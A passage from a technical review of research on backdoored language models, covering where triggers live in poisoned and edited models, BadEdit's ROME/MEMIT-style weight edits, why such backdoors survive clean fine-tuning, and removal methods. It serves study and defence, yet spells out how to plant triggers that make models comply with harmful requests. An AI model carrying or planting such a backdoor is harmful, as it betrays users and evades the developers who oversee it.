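The two studies' different methods may explain this. Lasnier and colleagues measured the probability of one correct next token and copied average head outputs, while Kulumba and colleagues compared the scores of whole sets of French and English words and copied each prompt's own activations. The late heads may do more to help the model choose the right French word than to help it choose French. They may also add to a signal that would be strong enough without them, which would fit the French ablation results. Patching the heads in layers 27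 and 30 and scoring the results with Kulumba and colleagues' measure would help decide between these explanations.

### How much comes from the training recipe

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect where a backdoor forms.

| Models | How the trigger entered training | Trigger | Parts that mattered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Ordinary fine-tuning, 3% of examples poisoned | Three-word phrase at a random place | MLP blocks in layers 2–4 and 6 |
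| Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 | Low-rank fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% poisoning rate | Sentences, a phrase or one word | 32 heads in some cases, more in others |
| Gaperon | Pre-training, amount not given | Three Latin words (nine tokens for French in the 8B model) | Many early heads, some late heads, the last MLP block |

Yu and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and the correction can respond to at most 16 independent directions in its input. They attached adapters to all the attention and MLP matrices but not to the embedding, so training couldn't change the trigger's embedding, which Lamparth and Reuel considered important in their own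 models. Whoever chooses where to attach the adapters limits which parts of the network training can change, much as an attacker does by freezing layers.

The trigger's length also affects which parts of the model carry it. A model can recognize a one-token trigger from its embedding alone. In Lamparth and Reuel's toy models, the trigger was an ordinary positive word, yet its activations formed a separate cluster after the first layer. No embedding can represent nine tokens at once, so attention heads have to combine them. Gaperon-8B uses early heads for this partly because the chosen trigger consists of Latin words that the model splits into nine tokens, though training determined which heads combine them.

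Yu and colleagues' results can't separate these influences, because their three backdoors differ in trigger, output and dataset all at once. In both models, the wrong-category backdoor was easier to remove than the fixed-refusal one, but this could be due to either the trigger or the output.

An attacker who controls the training procedure can also influence the heads directly. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes an extra loss term that trains several attention heads to concentrate on the trigger. Finding those heads afterwards would mostly show the effect of the loss term. The same caution applies to the ChatGLM trial, where Xiao and colleagues had fixed the neurons, and to BadEdit, which writes a backdoor into chosen layers.

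Some signs of a backdoor seem to appear under several training methods. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports distinctive attention patterns in poisoned models when the trigger is present, and a scanner based partly on these patterns recovered working triggers across a range of models and fine-tuning methods. But *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did much worse when the attacker trained either more or less aggressively than usual. A detector that works on one laboratory's models may therefore depend on that laboratory's training settings.

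### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples also changes a model in ways unrelated to a trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had a trigger backdoor. Most had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, and others had learned to give bad advice or to hide a secret word.

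For each model, they took 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the change that fine-tuning had made to the activations of the first five tokens,

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original),

in a middle layer. Adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent that had access to these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, and with 50 prompts, it succeeded in 39%.

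Minder and colleagues think δ is a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested became better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing in one piece of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In some models, the ordinary text also weakened the false facts that fine-tuning had taught.

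Researchers who compare a poisoned model with its original could easily mistake such a trace for the backdoor. Comparing two runs of the poisoned model, one with the trigger and one without, avoids much of the problem. If h is the original model's activation, fine-tuning adds δ on every input, and the trigger adds s, then the difference between the runs is (h + δ + s) − (h + δ) = s. Yu and colleagues and both Gaperon teams made comparisons within one model. Real networks aren't purely additive, though, so δ may still affect how strongly later layers respond to s.

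### Side effects in fine-tuned backdoors

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects in backdoored models. They fine-tuned about 800 of these from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly with 10% poisoned examples, and trained a clean model for comparison with each type. Some backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, and others make it label harmful requests as safe or write negatively, in general or about one person.

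The backdoored models' average scores on four standard ability tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean models'. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, individual scores changed by up to 10 points. They tended to fall in models with a compliance backdoor and rise in those trained to write negatively.

Many models also responded to strings that nobody had planted. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a compliance backdoor, half of the random tokens that Hughes and colleagues tried made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody would deploy models with such obvious faults, so low-compute fine-tuning gives an unrealistic picture of a serious attack.

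These faults also make the backdoor harder to locate. In a model that reacts to almost any added token, heads that respond to the trigger may just be responding to something unusual in the input. Lasnier and colleagues guard against this mistake by using fake triggers. Yu and colleagues compared inputs with and without the trigger, so their highest-scoring heads may include some that would react to other odd words.

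The backdoors in *ToxScreen* also raise doubts about whether triggers generally take over existing circuits. Hughes and colleagues calculated B, the strength of the model's activations along a direction associated with refusing, and measured how closely B's dependence on the weights θ was tied to the input x. Their measure σ₁ is the largest singular value of

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which is the most that a small change in the input can alter B's sensitivity to the weights. Planted triggers usually lowered σ₁ by at least 20%, while most other strings that caused compliance did not. They take this to mean that a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, whereas an ordinary jailbreak merely weakens its output. If so, a compliance trigger from fine-tuning may work differently from a language trigger from pre-training. But the measure covers only the weights in the last few layers,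 which Hughes and colleagues chose beforehand, so it can't show where the new route begins.

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether pruning removes backdoors before it removes general ability. Removing half of the attention heads lowered the average success rate of compliance backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell to about three quarters of their original level. Similar pruning lowered the success rate of negative-writing backdoors from 46% to about 26% and MMLU scores from 0.58 to about 0.44. They conclude that compliance backdoors occupy a sparser circuit than general knowledge, and that negative-writing backdoors are at least as spread out as that knowledge.

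The contrast is smaller after correcting for guessing, which gives about 0.25 on MMLU. The pruned models kept about 55% to 60% of their ability above chance, while the negative-writing backdoors kept 57% of their success and the compliance backdoors kept 33% to 48%. Many of the compliance backdoors can't have worked well to begin with if their average success was 21%. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the weights or parts, negative writing rose to between 61% and 81% while MMLU fell to chance. This is poor evidence that the backdoor survived, because another language model classified the tone and may have labeled broken text as negative.

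In a final experiment, Hughes and colleagues penalized any change in the model's activations and outputs on clean text during fine-tuning. Compliance backdoors then succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in matching models without the penalty. Negative-writing backdoors still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model whose general abilities collapsed. They suggest that switching off refusal requires changes that also affect clean text. If so, fine-tuning that prevents those side effects will produce a different compliance backdoor or none at all.

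## BadEdit: writing a backdoor into chosen layers of a language model

An attacker using model editing chooses which layers of a language model will hold a backdoor, then calculates the new weights with a formula. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted this technique from methods for changing single facts in a model, such as which city a landmark is in, and needed only 15 example texts per backdoor. The researchers chose the layers mainly from evidence about where models recall facts, so the backdoor's location reflects that choice. It isn't obvious that this evidence is relevant to triggers.

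### Facts as keys and values

An MLP block in a transformer has two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. BadEdit and the methods behind it treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. At each token's position, the first matrix and the non-linear function produce activations k, called the key. W turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. In BadEdit's example, the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value leads the model to "Tim Cook". An editor changes this fact by changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

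Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps ŴK as close as possible to V while giving the new key k* exactly the new value v*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

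where C = KKᵀ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each combination of inputs. Meng, Bau and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. For k*, they averaged the key at the last token of the subject's name over 50 random openings. They found v* by gradient descent, searching for a block output that would make the model predict the new fact. The search runs the rest of the network without changing it, so the value suits whatever the later layers already do.

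ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with MEMIT, whose update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and R is the difference between the desired values and the values W currently gives. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly to protect old memories. MEMIT balances errors on new keys against errors on old ones, so it doesn't force the new values to be exact.

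MEMIT also spreads the change over several consecutive layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. If L is the last edited layer, the edit at layer l aims to close 1/(L − l + 1) of the remaining gap. With three layers, the first closes a third, the second closes half of what is left, and the third closes the rest. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time.

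### An edit in two dimensions

Suppose the key is k = (0.6, 0.8), W currently turns it into (1, 0), and the attacker wants (1, 2). The gap is (0, 2). If C is the identity matrix, meaning that ordinary text uses both inputs equally and independently, ROME's change is the gap multiplied by the key, because this key has length 1:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 0 | 0 |
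| Second output | 1.2 | 1.6 |

For k itself, the second output rises by 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2, as intended. For the perpendicular key (0.8, −0.6), it changes by 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. For a key that partly overlaps with k, such as (1, 0), it rises by 1.2.

The matrix C reduces that damage for inputs that are common in ordinary text. If C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1, the second row of the change would be about (0.41, 2.19). The output for k would still rise by 2, but the output for (1, 0) would rise by only 0.41. With an identity matrix for C₀, MEMIT's formula would make only half of ROME's original change and move the output for k to (1, 1), because it would weight the new key no more than the old ones.

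The edit is confined to one matrix and responds to one input direction, but it changes every weight in the second row. In a real model, the key contains the activations of thousands of neurons, so the edit also involves thousands of neurons. Switching them off one at a time might show no effect, as with the 100 equal units in the earlier example.

The edit is easier to detect in the weights themselves. Every row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same list of numbers, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this property to identify the edited layer. The property comes from the update formula, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training on poisoned data to produce it.

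### From facts to triggers

A trigger is harder to store than a fact, because it can appear in any text and its key varies with the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore used several keys for one backdoor. They took 15 texts suited to the task, inserted the trigger at a random place in each, and recorded the key at the trigger's position. They then searched for values that would make the model produce the attacker's output. To protect normal behaviour, they also computed keys and values for the texts without the trigger. The change to layer l is

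Δˡ = R_b K_bᵀ(C + K_bK_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ(C + K_cK_cᵀ)⁻¹,

where K_b and K_c hold the keys from texts with and without the trigger, and C again represents ordinary text. R_b is the gap between the wanted and current values for texts with the trigger, divided by the same L − l + 1 as in MEMIT, and R_c is the gap for the clean texts. Everything in the formula is specific to layer l. Adding two separate solutions is a simplification, since an exact joint solution would put both sets of keys inside a single inverse.

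Each key adds at most one input direction to the change in a matrix. With 15 texts in two versions, a BadEdit backdoor in GPT2-XL responds to at most 30 of the 6,400 input directions in each matrix. But the edit can alter every weight in the three matrices that Li and colleagues changed, which hold about 31 million of the model's 1.5 billion parameters, or 2%.

Li and colleagues applied the edit in five batches, recalculating the keys and values for each one. Batching mattered most when the trigger was a common word. With the trigger "beautiful", going from two batches to five raised the attack's success rate on film reviews from 0% to 92.31%. They suspect that common words are harder to link to a new output because the model has already learned them well in many contexts.

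### Attack success and side effects

The main tests used GPT2-XL and GPT-J with the rare string "tq" as the trigger. The table gives attack success rates before and after further training on clean data. This training used each task's own full training set for the first two tasks and a general set of instructions and answers for the others.

| Task | Output with the trigger | GPT2-XL, before / after | GPT-J, before / after |
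|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | "Negative" | 100% / 100% | 100% / 89.34% |
| Sorting news by topic | "Sports" | 99.95% / 99.91% | 100% / 85.13% |
| Naming a person's mother tongue | "Hungarian" | 99.84% / 99.92% | 99.97% / 99.85% |
| Giving an opinion on a topic | A negative opinion | 96.40% / 82.50% | 96.92% / 84.39% |

In Falcon-7B and two sizes of Llama-2, the attack succeeded between 91.59% and 100% of the time across the same tasks.

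The edit barely affected normal behaviour. On unrelated questions about short passages, GPT2-XL gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time before the edit and 44.3% after. Its accuracy on clean film reviews stayed at 57.80%, but this is weak evidence because the model was already close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on the reviews was 86.12% before the edit and 86.08% after.

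When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned all of GPT2-XL on 15 reviews, the backdoor succeeded 73.65% of the time, and performance on the passage questions fell by about a quarter. Fine-tuning on all 67,349 reviews, half of them poisoned, raised success to 99.29%, but the share of passage questions answered exactly still fell to 31.6%. Training so heavily on one task probably caused part of this damage, so the comparison doesn't show that learned backdoors must have large side effects.

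The formula may explain why the edited backdoor survives clean training. The gradient for W is an error multiplied by the current key, so a training text mainly changes how W responds to keys like its own. Clean text almost never contains "tq", so training on it should change the response to that key very little. Li and colleagues chose rare triggers partly for this reason. Hong and colleagues got a similar effect in image classifiers by keeping the edited neurons nearly inactive on clean images. In both cases, survival depends on how rarely clean data activates the backdoor, so it is weak evidence of which layer the backdoor is in.

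The edit also seems to store something narrower than the idea of a negative review. When Li and colleagues reworded the task to use the label "Bad" instead of "Negative", attack success fell to 61.49% in GPT2-XL and 58.33% in GPT-J. The edit's values came from a search for what made "Negative" likely, so they may partly promote that word.

### Why those layers?

Li and colleagues edited layers 15 to 17 of GPT2-XL and layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J because of causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues had used to study facts. It involves three runs of the model. The first processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, random noise disrupts the embeddings of the subject's name, so the model usually loses the right answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation.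 If P is the probability of the right answer, the effect of that activation is

effect = P_restored − P_noisy.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL, noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, and attention mattered more there. Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the information to the final position.

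All of these measurements come from an unedited model recalling facts about named subjects. That model had no backdoor to trace, and it had learned no facts about "tq". An analyst who later finds the backdoor in layers 15 to 17 therefore learns only that Li and colleagues chose those layers based on an earlier study of factual recall. Finding the backdoor in MLP blocks rather than attention heads is equally uninformative, since the method edits only MLP blocks.

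For the other models, Li and colleagues don't explain their choice of layers or even link it to tracing. They edited layers 6 and 7 of Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B, and layers 10 and 11 of Llama-2-13B.

BadEdit also tested edits to other layers. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, attack success was close to 100% for edits anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35, but much lower in the first ten layers and the last five. The layers picked by tracing are at the early end of the range from 15 to 35, and an attacker could use many others in it about as successfully.

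The attacker didn't set the limits of that range, so they do reveal something about the network. An edit in the last five layers leaves few attention layers to carry the new value from the trigger to the end of the prompt, which may be why it fails. Very early layers may not yet represent the trigger distinctly enough. But these limits only show where this kind of edit can work. When Lamparth and Reuel examined a poisoned GPT-2 Medium, the important MLP blocks were all in the first quarter of the network, close to the region where BadEdit does badly. This is only a hint that the best layers for an edit can differ from the layers a learned backdoor uses, because the two models differ and the poisoned backdoor was weak.

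### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

BadEdit's choice of layers would have a better basis if causal tracing identified the best place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP outputs around each layer. They then used ROME at a range of layers to replace the fact with a false one, and scored the edit by

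rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

Hase and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) between the strength of a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and how easily the fact could be edited there. The correlation should be positive if editing works best where the model stores a fact. In most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

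ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably comes mostly from the last layer's poor results, and tracing had little variation left to explain. The conclusion still holds in tests with more room for a difference, where Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment.

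The ROME paper offers some evidence that causal tracing can show where to edit. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalized best to rephrased prompts around layer 18, close to the tracing peak. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped to identify the right token, but object that an average over facts can hide the lack of any relationship between tracing results and editing success for individual facts. In GPT-J, tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 could change them.

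The two groups may disagree less than this suggests. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing could correctly locate a fact without helping anyone choose which of those layers to edit. Hase and colleagues similarly hypothesize that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Their experiments cover only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

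Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They wanted to make Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, answer more truthfully. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting those heads' outputs by the average difference between true and false answers improved the model far more than shifting the outputs of 16 random heads in the same way. On its own, this would look like good evidence that the 16 heads control truthfulness.

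But the shift came from the same activations as the probes, so it may simply have suited the heads selected with the probes. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing random heads worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning every layer's attention output. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough to match that fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the probe tests. The selected heads kept a small advantage only when the model chose among prepared answers instead of writing its own.

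BadEdit also searches for the best value at the layers it edits, so its high success rates have the same weakness as evidence. They show that an optimized edit to layers 15 to 17 can produce the attacker's output, but so can one to layers 25 to 27. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness, which many parts of a model may influence. BadEdit's test of different layers suggests that a trigger is not tied to a few parts any more tightly than truthfulness is.

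### The layers that still have to carry the signal

Restoring the original matrices removes a BadEdit backdoor completely, so it is unusually clear where the backdoor was inserted. But the backdoor also relies on parts of the model that the attacker didn't edit. The edit adds a value to the residual stream at the trigger's position and changes no attention weights, so existing attention heads after layer 17 must carry the signal to the final position, and later MLP blocks may alter it on the way. Blocking those heads should therefore stop the backdoor.

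Activation patching on an edited model could thus find important heads in, say, layer 25. These heads would matter because of how the original model moves information, and their role would probably resemble the one Meng, Bau and colleagues found for late attention in recalling facts. The same heads might also carry a learned backdoor's signal. If so, the two backdoors would look alike in the later layers for reasons unrelated to how either was inserted.

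The layers before the edit also matter, because they compute the key. BadEdit works with the trigger "Embourgeoisement", which GPT2-XL splits into seven tokens. Earlier attention heads must first combine these tokens, as they do with Gaperon-8B's Latin trigger. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) relies on the earlier layers even more. It uses an update like MEMIT's, spread over a chosen set of layers, but computes the key from the trigger together with the word or words before it, to make the model respond to the combination.

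Qiu and colleagues used fewer than 30 examples to edit Llama-2-7b-chat and Baichuan2-7b-chat. They wanted the model to complete a task, such as summarizing an article, and add the attacker's content, rather than output a single label. Using more examples did not increase success proportionally, and they infer that a few are enough to connect the trigger to the output. The rest of the response has to come from abilities the model already had, so finding the edited layers would explain what starts the planted content but not how the model writes a summary around it.

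*DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that an edited model may also begin the planted response and then revert to a refusal. The edit therefore does not necessarily control the whole behaviour.

### Edited and poisoned backdoors in the same study

Few studies examine both kinds of backdoor with the same method. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested one removal method on backdoors inserted by ordinary fine-tuning, by BadEdit and by RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings of its answers. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model to give a fixed response to two new triggers. This tends to make the attacker's unknown trigger produce the same response. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the new triggers appear, which usually disables the attacker's trigger too.

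In the main tests, the method left attack success at 9.2% or less for all three kinds of backdoor. Attack success was 23.07% in a further test where the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words. The method is useful to a defender, but its success isn't evidence that the backdoors were in similar places. It retrains the model on examples with triggers, so it could overwrite a backdoor wherever it was.

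Lin and colleagues measured the backdoor's location in two of the three cases by making one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it could attend to. In a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the trigger "Current year 2024", disrupting a head in layer 18 lowered attack success by about 40%. In a model with an RLHF backdoor, the most sensitive layers were 5 and 11, where attack success fell by 97%. They did not report this measurement for the BadEdit model, so their results don't show whether an edited backdoor depends on different heads from a learned one.

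Even the two trained backdoors are hard to compare, because their triggers, outputs and training data all differed. In Qwen2.5, the drop was between 39.8% and 43.2% for every head in the layer, so the test identified a layer but no particular head. Yu and colleagues used almost the same trigger phrase in the same model, but removing 32 heads barely weakened their backdoor. Yu's team planted a fixed refusal, while Lin and colleagues made the model start its answers with "Aha", and the two teams also trained the model and disrupted the heads differently. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

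Further training can also change a backdoor's location. After Lin and colleagues added their two known triggers to the Qwen2.5 model, the original trigger depended most on layer 4 instead of layer 18, and disrupting one attention head in layer 4 caused a drop of about 94%. They say the backdoors came to share a pathway. But the original trigger now produced the response taught with the new triggers, so the measurement may reflect a new behaviour rather than the old one in a new location.

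*BadEdit* also compares its method with fine-tuning only the first five layers of GPT2-XL or the first three of GPT-J. With 15 examples, the fine-tuned backdoor reached 91.21% success on film reviews in GPT2-XL, but this fell to 4.78% after further fine-tuning on clean data, while BadEdit's success rate stayed at 100%. The two methods differ in both which layers they change and how they change them, and the small number of examples puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. A fairer test would fine-tune only the three matrices that BadEdit edits, using the same trigger and output, and then patch the same heads in both models. The choice of layers could then not explain any difference in which heads matter.
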